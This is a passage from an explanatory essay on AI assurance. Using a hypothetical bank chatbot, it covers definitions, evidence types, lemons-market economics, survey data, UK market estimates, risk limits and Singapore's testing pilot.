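# Evidence-based AI assurance: showing what an AI system can do, where it fails and what risk remains

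## What AI assurance is and what its evidence consists of

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. A bank that wants to offer its customers a chatbot, for example, needs to know what the chatbot does well, where it fails and what harm it could still do after the bank has taken precautions. The bank's regulator needs to know much the same. Assurance gives them both evidence, because they can't answer these questions by trying the chatbot for an afternoon and have little reason to rely on the seller's word.

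The usual British definition of AI assurance comes from the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), guidance for organisations new to the subject. It describes assurance as measuring and evaluating "reliable, standardised, and accessible evidence about the capabilities of these systems". Assurance also covers the systems' limitations, their risks and the measures against those risks.

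As a hypothetical example, a bank runs an assistant that answers about 100,000 typed customer questions a month about accounts, cards and fees. The bank licenses the underlying language model, the trained component that produces the text, from a technology company. It adds its own instructions, price list and rules on when to pass a customer to staff. The technology company is the developer, and the bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use.

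Assessing a model is different from assessing the system built on it. The UK government illustrates the distinction with GPT-4, a model, and ChatGPT, the product through which people use it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a paper in favour of independent certification, includes the assessment of deployed systems as well as models among its design requirements. Testing only the model can miss faults elsewhere in the system. For example, a bank's chatbot built on an excellent model will still quote last year's overdraft fee if someone loaded last year's price list.

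### From company accounts to AI

Accountants used the term "assurance" before it was applied to AI. The ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, uses it to mean the comfort someone can take from an engagement such as the yearly audit of a company's accounts. The word "audit" is older and comes from the Latin for "I hear", because early auditors often listened while someone read the accounts aloud.

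Accountants recognise an assurance engagement by five features. It involves three parties: one prepares the information, one relies on it, and a practitioner gives a conclusion about it. It also needs a suitable subject matter, criteria to judge it by, evidence that the practitioner gathers, and a written report of the conclusion. If a practitioner carries out a set of agreed checks and reports only the facts found, the ICAEW does not count the work as assurance, because nobody has drawn a conclusion. On that reading, a page of AI test scores can serve only as evidence for assurance.

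Other industries built similar arrangements. In *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), the UK government gives the example of a supermarket ready meal. The shopper can trust the meal because the manufacturer follows food safety standards and relies on standards for farms and other suppliers. An employer who buys an AI recruiting tool is in roughly the same position as the supermarket, and so is the bank with its licensed model.

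That post came from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, which published a plan for an AI assurance industry eight months later, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). The roadmap cited financial reporting, product safety, quality management and cyber security as fields where independent assessors already did this work. It described AI assurance services as "evaluating and communicating reliable evidence" about trustworthiness. The 2024 definition added "standardised" and "accessible", which fit two problems the CDEI had described in 2021. The market was fragmented, with little agreement on what to assess systems against, and it was difficult to get evidence to people at a level they could use, which the CDEI called a "communication problem".

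### Measuring, evaluating, communicating

Measuring, as the government uses the term, means gathering numerical or descriptive data on how a system functions, along with documents about its design and management. Suppose the bank takes 2,000 questions from past customer messages, puts them to the assistant and has staff check each answer against its terms and price list. They find that 40 answers, or 2%, are wrong.

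Evaluation determines whether 2% is good enough by comparing the measurement with a benchmark or requirement and considering what the errors could lead to. The bank had claimed that at most 1% of the answers that reach customers are wrong. A claim is a statement that evidence can support or refute. At 2%, the assistant does not meet that claim. Of the 40 wrong answers, 30 misstated a fee, which is worse than the percentage suggests because customers act on fees. So the bank adds a program that compares every fee in a draft answer with the current price list and passes mismatches to staff. When the bank runs the 2,000 questions again, the program stops the 30 answers with wrong fees, and the other 10 wrong answers still get through.

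An organisation can communicate the result in an internal report, a dashboard, a public statement or, in time, a certificate. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned against "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". If the bank's board reads about the 10 remaining errors but its customers read only that the assistant is "rigorously tested", the customers cannot use that statement to decide how far to rely on an answer.

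A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not its developer intended it. The bank's assistant can answer English questions about card fees, which is a capability. It may also be able to give passable tax advice, which would be a capability even though nobody at the bank asked for it. A limitation is a condition under which the system fails or nobody has shown that it works. All 2,000 test questions were in English, so Polish is a limitation of this assistant even if it answers well in Polish.

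Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Ten wrong answers in 2,000 is 0.5%, so at 100,000 questions a month, about 500 wrong answers would reach customers, some of whom will lose money as a result. This estimate holds only while the safeguard is working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that effective technical safeguards do not ensure safety on their own, because developers and deployers adopt and implement them unevenly. Another bank could license the same model without the price check and carry a much larger residual risk.

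### Trust, trustworthiness and justified trust

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, and either can easily exist without the other. The extended version of the CDEI's roadmap sets out the combinations. People who trust an untrustworthy system have misplaced their trust and run risks they do not see. If they distrust a trustworthy system, they lose the benefit of a good tool. Trust is justified when the system is trustworthy and people trust it because the evidence shows that it is.

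O'Neill concludes from this distinction that nobody can produce trust directly, because the other party gives or withholds it. An audit can only show whether trust would be well placed, and she thinks an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having. She also thinks opinion polls are a poor guide. A 2007 British poll found that 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but these figures describe the respondents' attitudes and give little information about any particular doctor. A survey showing that customers love the bank's assistant has the same defect, because they may love it for being quick and polite without knowing that it got the fee wrong.

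How much evidence is enough depends on who is deciding, what they are deciding and what is at stake. The US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. The bank's evidence might justify letting the assistant explain fees but fall far short of justifying loan decisions. No amount of evidence removes the need for trust completely. O'Neill observes in another text, on a University of Cambridge site, that we need trust because guarantees are incomplete, and that we can do without it where we have proof.

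AI assurance should guard against what accountants call "false assurance", which is unjustified confidence that can mislead decisions. Fraud or an honest misunderstanding can cause it. The ICAEW gives the example of the common belief that auditors vouch for a company's whole annual report, when their opinion covers only the financial statements. A bank customer makes the same mistake if they read that "the model passed safety testing" and conclude that its answers about the bank's fees are right.

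### What the three adjectives demand

The 2024 guidance leaves "reliable", "standardised" and "accessible" without definitions of their own, but the older fields supply most of what the words need.

Evidence is reliable if another competent tester would reach the same finding and the finding bears on the claim. Accountants call the first quality reliability and the second relevance, and they also require a sufficient quantity of evidence. In the UK definition, "reliable" has to cover both qualities because neither of the other adjectives covers relevance. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) give an example in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST. A buyer wants to know whether a coffee pot is electrically safe, but the maker tests it against a standard that covers the cord and not the heating element. Other laboratories could confirm the result, and the buyer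 still wouldn't know whether the pot is safe.

Standardised evidence makes it possible to compare AI systems. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that consumers, governments and business buyers must be able to rank systems by trustworthiness. That requires common tests and common ways of reporting, which technical standards are largely meant to provide. O'Neill illustrates the dangers of ranking with the school league table that counts exam passes per pupil. Any parent can read the table and any school can be placed on it, but it assumes that a pass in one subject equals a pass in another, which goes well beyond the evidence.

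Evidence is accessible only if the person deciding can obtain it, understand it and use it. Assurance reports are often hard to obtain, since some go only to named clients. Making evidence understandable is harder. O'Neill gives the example of medical consent forms, which patients sign but frequently cannot follow. Even if the doctors are entirely trustworthy and the forms are complete, a patient who cannot follow the form is no better able to judge.

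The bank's test shows how evidence can meet two of the demands but not the third. Suppose a second team repeats the test and also finds 10 wrong answers, and the bank publishes the result on one plain page. The evidence is then reliable for the bank's claim and accessible to its customers, but it is not standardised. If a rival bank reports 0.3% on its own questions, marked by its own rules, customers cannot tell whether its assistant is better or its questions are easier. If both banks used a well-known public test of general knowledge instead, their scores would be comparable but would be weak evidence for a claim about fees. A shared test of banking questions would be a remedy, but somebody would have to write it, maintain it and persuade both banks to use it.

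### Who does the assessing

The terms for who carries out an assessment are older than AI and fairly exact. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the organisation that provides the product assesses it. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a customer does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

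The labels depend on whose interests the assessor represents and who controls the assessment. An internal audit of the assistant is still a first-party assessment if a consultant runs it under the bank's control. If the bank tests the licensed model before buying it, the bank is a second party. ISO/IEC also lists regulators who protect consumers as an example of second parties, because they represent users' interests. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "third-party" more loosely, for assessors outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A separate department of the same company could meet that definition, so anyone who reads "independently assessed" on a product needs to check which meaning applies. The CDEI thought that commercial interests would often make first- and second-party assessment insufficient for justified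 trust.

An audit is a structured examination against criteria fixed beforehand. In AI, the word covers two different activities, as the CDEI noted in 2021. In a compliance audit, someone reviews an organisation's records and practices against rules. In a bias audit, testers submit inputs, such as two equally good CVs, one under a white British name and one under a South Asian name, and examine the outputs. Kim and colleagues regard audits as mostly looking for faults in outcomes after release. They treat audit as one part of assurance, which also examines how people built the system and helps them improve it along the way, though they acknowledge that many writers use "audit" for all of this. In *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, reported on interviews with British assurance providers, who complained that nobody had agreed which services count as AI assurance.

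Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC calls such a statement a declaration when the provider makes it about its own product. Neither is in itself a legal guarantee. Accreditation is an authoritative body's confirmation that a testing laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. The CDEI calls this "checking the checkers". In the UK, the national accreditation body, UKAS, accredits laboratories that test for asbestos, among many others. If someone offered to certify the bank's assistant, accreditation would show that the certifier was competent to assess it.

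### Kinds of evidence

Assessors draw on five broad kinds of evidence, each with a characteristic weakness.

| Kind | What it consists of | Example from the invented bank | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Behaviour measured on chosen inputs | 10 wrong answers to 2,000 questions | Covers only what the testers thought to ask |
| Documents | Descriptions of design, data and intended use | The developer's published account of the model | The organisation under assessment usually writes them |
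| Process records | Traces of how people built, approved and changed the system | A log of who approved each new price list | Careful procedure can still produce a poor system |
| Field data | What happens in real use | Monthly complaints and corrected answers | Arrives after release, and many errors go unreported |
| Expert judgement | Reasoned opinion where measurement runs out | A debt adviser's view of how customers in difficulty may misread an answer | Experts disagree |

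The right mixture of evidence depends on the question. The CDEI describes a range from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement, to impact assessment, a structured judgement about harms that nobody can yet observe. Proof works where the requirement is precise. Nobody can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair, so an assessor has to judge fairness from tests, records and opinion together. Assessors often set out this reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a main claim to its evidence.

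Process records need care because they are plentiful and reassuring. Kim and colleagues designed a method that assesses both process and outcomes by interviewing the people involved with a system and examining its data and results. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency. They take it as widely accepted that good design and governance shape how a system later behaves, but they have not shown this, and they say that doing so would take long studies across many fields. Until those studies are done, the bank's approval log is a reason to expect that customers get correct fees, but the evidence on whether they do is in the marked answers.

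## Why consumers, investors and regulators need it

The bank's customers, shareholders and regulator can read its 2,000 marked answers only if the bank shows them. The bank in turn knows less about the language model than the technology company that trained it. Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows more about the product than the other, and most arguments for AI assurance start from this problem.

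Customers may not learn how reliable a product is even after using it for a while. Suppose a customer asks the assistant ten questions a year. At the current error rate of 0.5%, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer is about 5%. Without the bank's price check, the error rate would be 2% and the chance about 18%. More than four in five customers would therefore get a year of correct answers even from the worse version, and some of the others would never discover that a fee was wrong.

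### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* shows how unequal information can shrink a market or stop trade altogether. His example is second-hand cars, where a "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The owner has driven the car and knows whether it is good, but the buyer can't tell and so offers a price that suits the average car. That price is too low for some owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the remaining cars falls, so buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. In the extreme case nobody trades, even though some buyers would pay what the owner of a good car wants for it if they knew it was good.

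For example, in a hypothetical market, small banks buy finished customer-service assistants from suppliers. Half of the assistants are good. A good assistant is worth £100,000 to a bank, and its supplier won't sell it for less than £70,000. The other half are poor. A poor assistant is worth £20,000 to a bank, and its supplier won't sell it for less than £10,000. Everyone knows these figures, but only the supplier knows whether its assistant is good or poor.

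If banks could tell good assistants from poor ones, both kinds would sell, and each sale of a good one would make the bank and its supplier £30,000 better off in total. Because they can't, a bank will pay at most the average value, £60,000. Suppliers of good assistants need £70,000, so they leave the market. Banks realise that only poor assistants remain and pay no more than £20,000. The market fails even though nobody overpays, because good assistants that banks want go unsold. If five in eight assistants were good, however, the average value would reach £70,000 and suppliers of good assistants could stay.

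Suppose a test costs the supplier £5,000, and every good assistant passes it and every poor one fails. Buyers now value certified assistants at £100,000 and their suppliers need £75,000, so trade resumes. The test reduces the gain from £30,000 to £25,000.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Let q be the probability that a poor assistant passes, and suppose that every supplier of a poor assistant has it tested. For every 100 good assistants with a certificate there are then 100q poor ones, and the average certified assistant is worth (100 + 20q)/(1 + q) thousand pounds.

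| Chance that a poor assistant passes (q) | Poor share of certified assistants | Average value of a certified assistant | Do good suppliers get the £75,000 they need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | £100,000 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 17% | £86,700 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 29% | £77,100 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 33% | £73,300 | No |
| 1 | 50% | £60,000 | No |

The average value equals £75,000 when q is 25/55, or about 0.45. Above that, good suppliers leave again, and the certificate loses its value because only poor suppliers would want one. The test does not have to be perfect to deter poor suppliers. If certified assistants sell for their average value, a poor supplier with less than about a 7% chance of passing has no financial reason to pay £5,000 to try.

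The used-car comparison fits AI badly in one respect. The owner of a used car knows how it drives, but a developer who knows how it trained its model may still have no idea how that model will answer a Polish customer's question about overdrafts at a particular bank. In that case, testing produces information that neither the supplier nor the buyer had, and the supplier has its own reason to want the result.

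### Why sellers do not simply disclose

In theory, a good supplier that can prove its quality for free does not need a certifier, because it will publish the proof rather than accept the average price. The American economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that this reasoning leads all but the worst supplier to disclose. Suppose five AI assistants are worth £100,000, £80,000, £60,000, £40,000 and £20,000. If nobody discloses anything, buyers offer the average, £60,000, so the best supplier publishes its proof and charges £100,000. The remaining four are worth £50,000 on average, so the supplier of the £80,000 assistant publishes too. The average falls to £40,000 and then to £30,000, until only the worst supplier has not disclosed and buyers can infer that its assistant is worth £20,000. Economists call this process unravelling.

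Unravelling requires that buyers can verify what the seller discloses, that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers treat silence as bad news. AI suppliers can report only the public tests on which their models do well. Disclosure can also be expensive for an honest firm. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* points out that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and anyone who wants to sue a guide to them. A risk that the firm recorded and did not fix may hurt it more than one it never acknowledged, while a rival that publishes little avoids these costs. If good suppliers keep quiet for such reasons, buyers can no longer infer much from silence.

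*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of the same pattern in other markets. Makers of healthier food tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy food often do not. Compulsory labels change what people buy. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades prominently, their practices improved and customers moved to the better ones. Public report cards in healthcare influenced patients' choices, but they also led some providers to select lower-risk patients, which improves the score without improving the care. Most of this evidence comes from products that are much simpler to grade than an AI system.

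Erlei and colleagues also simulated a small AI market that included lemons. They recruited 330 people online and asked each of them to make 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was misleadingly high for a third of the lemons. A final group also saw a score for data quality, which was enough to identify every lemon.

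Participants who saw the accuracy score used the AI about as often as those who did not, but they picked different systems. When three of the ten systems were lemons, those who saw the score earned the equivalent of about 1.2 more correct answers in every ten. With six lemons the gain was about 0.8, and with nine the researchers found no reliable gain. In the nine-lemon case, three of the four high-scoring systems were lemons, so the score had much the same defect as the invented test with a high q.

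Complete information did not lead people to use the AI as much as they should have. The 30 people in the final group faced nine lemons but could always find the one good system. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it, although people in earlier studies were only 50% to 60% accurate on such tasks by themselves. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and a lingering distrust of AI may explain this. The experiment tests only the buyers' half of Akerlof's model, because the researchers fixed the price and sellers could not leave.

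### Consumer trust

In its 2024 guidance, the UK government promises that with assurance, consumers will have a basis for trusting that products work as intended, industry will invest with confidence, and regulators will be able to monitor compliance while firms continue to innovate. The first promise is based on the idea that people who do not trust AI will be cautious about using it.

The largest recent survey on the subject only partly supports that idea. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. While 54% were wary of trusting AI, 72% accepted its use and 66% used it regularly. Many people evidently use AI without trusting it very much. A partial explanation is that respondents had more faith in AI's technical ability than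 in its safety, security and effects on society. A customer can therefore find the bank's assistant useful and still worry about what the bank does with the conversation.

Gillespie and colleagues asked each respondent about one of four subjects, chosen at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in recruitment and promotion, or AI in general. The 54% is an average over all four, so it is weak evidence about any one product. KPMG, an accounting and advisory network that sells assurance services, helped fund the work, although the University of Melbourne team ran it independently.

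Trust in AI and use of it are correlated across countries. In emerging economies, 57% of people trust AI and 80% use it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Trust may encourage use, but people may also come to trust a tool because they use it. People in emerging economies are also more likely to have had AI training, which could raise both trust and use.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the US public and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Respondents might answer differently if they had seen good evidence about a particular company, but these figures don't show whether they would.

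The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held focus groups with 35 members of the public for *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). Participants did not think assurance would be trustworthy if it came only from a developer with a profit to make. They wanted more information about high-risk uses, but for other uses they were content with shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a recommendation or a quality mark. Thirty-five people can't represent a country, and what they said may differ from what they do when, for example, a chatbot tells them the fee for a card payment abroad. Experiments in which people choose between labelled products give better evidence of how people behave.

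### Investment and adoption

Investors face a larger version of the customers' problem because they may have to judge a company's AI before it has many customers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* describes a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% thought their own firm had expertise in the subject, and 14% rated their firm's ability to assess the risks as good. If investors cannot tell which companies have better practices, they cannot pay more for those companies' shares. This is the lemons argument applied to investment, though the opinions of 56 people are weak evidence for it.

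The same paper cites surveys by the consultancy Bain and the technology company IBM as evidence that firms that invest in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. Again, the cause is unclear. A well-run company with money to spare may do both, and a company that plans to use a lot of AI has more reason to set up controls first. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare similar firms with and without assurance, preferably assigned at random.

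The other support comes from argument or modelling. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks assurance can show investors that a company has reduced its risk of expensive failures. *AI regulation*, from the British consultancy Frontier Economics, models the effects of regulation and concludes that extra consumer trust could offset some of its costs. Nobody has yet observed this offset, and its size in the model comes from assumptions about how people respond.

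Buyers have practical reasons to pay for assurance. DSIT found that most of those who seek it want to protect their reputation. Defence buyers want it partly to check what AI suppliers tell them, according to the trade association techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026). Similarly, the small banks in the invented market would pay for a test result if it kept them from spending £60,000 on an assistant worth £20,000.

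But AI has spread despite a lack of assurance. Gillespie and colleagues found that 58% of employees used AI regularly at work, and most of these users relied on free public tools instead of ones their employer provided. The argument that assurance encourages adoption is more convincing for uses such as medical diagnosis or lending, where mistakes have serious consequences and the organisation must answer for them, than for drafting an email.

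### Regulatory monitoring

A financial regulator supervises far too many firms to test every chatbot with 2,000 questions. If each bank keeps test results and records that others can check, the regulator can read those first and focus its own effort on the doubtful cases. The DRCF notes that its member regulators have powers to investigate how firms' AI systems operate, and that they also consider the assurance market important.

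Firms could use help producing this evidence. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, commissioned by DSIT, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulation. Nearly all respondents had heard of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%). Far fewer had heard of model cards (37%), which are short published descriptions of a model, or red teaming (35%), in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

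These figures show that many firms are unsure how to satisfy a regulator. They do not show that assurance evidence helps regulators catch more faults or catch them sooner. The best available evidence for that is the analogy with restaurant inspections and similar schemes. The analogy is imperfect because restaurant inspectors see the kitchen for themselves, while AI firms usually decide what to put in their own reports. Firms also have even less reason to volunteer bad news to a regulator that can fine them than to a customer. Lawmakers can address this by requiring firms to keep evidence and hand it over.

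### How large the assurance market is

The UK already has a market for AI assurance, which suggests that some buyers find it useful. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,600 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it, so it differs from sales.

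The 524 firms consist of 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms such as large professional-services companies, 84 specialists in AI assurance and 33 organisations that use AI and do their own assurance. The largest group, the developers, makes the products that need assuring. The specialists account for £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the £1.01 billion total, so the total should not be read as the amount of independent checking that goes on.

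The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524 but later puts the number of "UK-based assurance firms" at 161. It attributes the second figure to the same 2024 research and does not reconcile the two. No combination of the four groups adds up to 161. Both figures could be correct if the smaller count leaves out foreign companies that sell assurance in Britain, as the words "UK-based" suggest.

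The forecasts differ because they rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* forecasts a market of £6.53 billion by 2035. It assumes that the market will keep growing at roughly the pace of the previous five years, even if many of its present obstacles remain. That is about 18% a year from £1.01 billion in 2024. The roadmap's later forecast of £18.8 billion by 2035 assumes that barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed. It would require growth of about 30% a year from the same starting point.

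The whole British AI sector had a gross value added of £11.8 billion in 2024, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. The higher forecast for AI assurance in 2035 is more than 50% above that. Assurance could reach that size if AI grows enormously, but the forecast assumes favourable conditions. A paper that the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, helped to publish makes an even bolder forecast of more than £18 billion a year for the UK by 2030. That paper argues for government support, and it counts firms working on the safety, security and reliability of AI products, which can include much more than assurance. In 2026 techUK's *One year on* still quoted the 2024 estimate and the £18.8 billion forecast, so the more recent discussion does not add new measurements.

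Frontier Economics believes that the AI assurance market is smaller than it should be, and gives four reasons. The first is information asymmetry. The second is that a firm which pays for assurance also benefits others. If careful banks make chatbots more reliable in general, customers will think better of careless banks' chatbots too, so each bank has an incentive to let the others pay. The third is uncertainty about where the AI market is going, and the fourth is a failure to coordinate, as when buyers and assessors each wait for the other to settle on a standard. DSIT's estimate of the gap between current turnover and possible demand is very uncertain, ranging from £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion.

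Buyers also find it hard to judge the quality of assurance. The UK government concedes that the quality of the assurance on offer is unclear. It cites a study by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. In the invented market, the small banks would be relying on a test without knowing q. A good testing laboratory could then lose business to a lax one that charges less, for the same reason that good assistants lost out to poor ones.

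### Misplaced trust, reputation and liability

People's distrust of AI does not mean that they should trust it more. O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness counts against that conclusion, and so does evidence that people sometimes rely on AI too much. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people used the AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. When nine in ten systems were lemons and participants had no way to identify them all, they still handed over about a third of their decisions.

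Good assurance would lower trust in some products. In the invented market, a reliable test raises the price of a good assistant to as much as £100,000 and limits the price of a poor one to £20,000, when a hopeful bank might otherwise have offered £60,000 for it. If average trust in AI fell after such a test appeared, that would not mean assurance had failed. A government that measures success by how many people trust AI, or how fast they adopt it, would miss this.

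Besides testing, guarantees and brand names can also repair a lemons market, as Akerlof's paper discusses. Suppose a supplier sells its assistant to a bank for £100,000 and promises to pay back £80,000 if it turns out to be poor. A good supplier never has to pay, but a poor supplier that makes the same promise keeps only £20,000. It would have got the same amount by selling its product honestly, so it gains nothing by pretending. Legal liability for faulty products can work in the same way, and insurers who take on the risk have a reason to check quality themselves.

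The promise works only if the bank can prove that the assistant is poor. If the bank can prove this only half the time, the imitator pays out £40,000 on average and keeps £60,000, so pretending becomes profitable again. The supplier would have to promise £160,000 to restore the deterrent, and a small company may not have the money to pay a claim. The bank also needs records and tests to prove its case, so liability tends to increase demand for assurance evidence, even though it also replaces some of it.

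Reputation has a similar limit, because it disciplines a supplier only if the supplier depends on repeat business and customers notice faults and talk about them. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that people find it hard to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions even after using it, and in a large market one customer's experience does little to help the next. Customers will catch some faults quickly, such as an overdraft fee that doesn't match next month's statement. But if the assistant were slower to pass customers with poor English to a member of staff, each customer would see only their own conversation, and somebody would have to compare thousands of conversations to find the pattern.

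## Deciding what has to be shown, and how strongly

Before the bank can show that its assistant is safe enough, or a customer can prove that it is not, somebody has to define "safe enough", because no test result could contradict the phrase as it stands. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, defines each part of a similar claim, that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The pump is the one in a particular design document, and routine use is what the treatment guidelines describe. "Adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced every hazard on a list of three as far as is reasonably practicable: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. Engineers can gather evidence on each of these hazards.

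### Setting the limits

The bank begins by describing the whole system, which includes the licensed model, the bank's instructions and price list, the rules for passing customers to staff, the price check, and a look-up that lets the assistant read the logged-in customer's account. The assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, each treated for simplicity as a single question and answer. The bank intends the assistant to answer questions in English about accounts, cards and fees, but it can foresee other uses. Some customers will write in Polish or ask whether to skip a loan payment, and a few people will try to trick the assistant into revealing somebody else's balance.

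The next step is to list who could be harmed and how. A customer who hears the wrong fee may pay a charge they would have avoided. A customer in debt may get a polite answer when they needed a person. The assistant may also disclose the account details of someone who has never used it. Checklists help identify such harms. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The customer in debt fits none of these very well, so the bank should also ask its call-centre staff what goes wrong.

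Each harm then needs an acceptable level. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, offers two ways to set one. For some failures, a single case in testing is unacceptable, and the developer must fix the fault and test again. For others, the evaluator can compare the system with its earlier version, similar products or people who do the same job.

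Suppose the bank finds that its telephone staff misstate a fee in 0.2% of their answers. It adopts 0.2% as the assistant's limit, which allows 200 misstated fees a month, and keeps its existing limit of 1% for all wrong answers. For disclosure of another customer's data, the bank allows no cases in testing and at most one in a million conversations in use, or about one a year. This limit is much stricter because the bank can't undo a disclosure the way it can refund a fee.

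*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons have a weakness, because many of the people or older systems used as the baseline were never formally certified. If the bank's telephone staff are careless about fees, a limit based on their performance allows the AI system to make just as many mistakes.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between making a very strong claim with little confidence and making a weaker, numerical claim with more confidence. The bank might prefer to advertise that no wrong fee will ever reach a customer, but the 0.2% limit is a claim that evidence can support.

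Finally, the bank chooses evidence in proportion to the stakes. The UK government recommends a small range of techniques for low-risk uses and a fuller combination for high-risk ones. An assistant that gave only branch opening hours might need just a short test. For fees, 2,000 new and representative questions without a single misstated fee would support the 0.2% limit with 95% confidence. The same approach is impractical for disclosure, because a limit of one in a million would take about three million test conversations without a disclosure. The bank therefore has to rely mostly on restricting which records the assistant can read, and it pays people to try to get round the restriction.

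### Why a model's results do not carry over

The technology company's test results do not answer the bank's question, though the company may have tested its model far more thoroughly than the bank could. Singapore AISI gives the example of hallucination, in which a model makes things up. This could mean a false historical fact in a general-purpose model, or an invented refund policy in a customer-service chatbot. No public test of general knowledge would detect the invented policy, because none contains questions about this bank's refunds.

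The parts the bank adds can also make the answers worse, as an old price list does, or better, as the price check did. The product may therefore perform better or worse than the model's score, though the score can help the bank choose between models and decide where to look for faults.

To test the product, evaluators need to access it as customers do, with the same filters, tools and memory of earlier conversations. Even then, the bank's results can go out of date. Lee and colleagues note that applications often depend on models that outside companies maintain and may change without notice.

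### How 17 organisations chose their tests

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tried out this kind of product testing in 2025. According to the *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, the pilot matched 17 organisations that deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or on its way to release, the tester had to come from outside the organisation, and the tests had to cover the application and not only its model. The deployers, which included banks, a hospital and an airport, named the risks that mattered most to them and worked with the testers on measures and test data.

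Participants found it harder to decide what to test than to run the tests. Deployers most often worried about inaccuracy, followed by breaches of rules specific to the use and unsafe content. Testers used standard benchmarks in only five cases, to test for general risks such as toxic content and not to check answers against a deployer's own documents. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or producing suitable test data.

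Even a familiar measure can require a choice between definitions. "Faithfulness" sometimes means that the source documents support everything in an answer, and sometimes only that they do not contradict it. Suppose the bank's assistant promises a replacement card in five days and the bank's documents do not mention delivery times. The answer is faithful only in the second sense. Averages can also mislead, because a single error, such as the wrong number of polyps in a summary of a colonoscopy report, may make the whole summary useless however good the rest is.

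An application at Changi General Hospital summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. The tester, Softserve, compared the final text with an expert's version. It also checked whether the application had extracted the right facts, and whether the recommendation followed from those facts under the standard medical guideline. When a summary scored badly, the hospital could see which step had failed.

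The pilot is good evidence of how firms test, but much weaker evidence that testing helps. The organisers did not ask to see the results, so they cannot report how reliable the applications were or whether they improved. Many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work each, and most testers used a few hundred test cases, too few to show that an application stays within a limit such as the bank's 0.2%. The organisers have continued to match deployers with testers since July 2025 through a successor programme, which the OECD lists as the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

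### The assurance case

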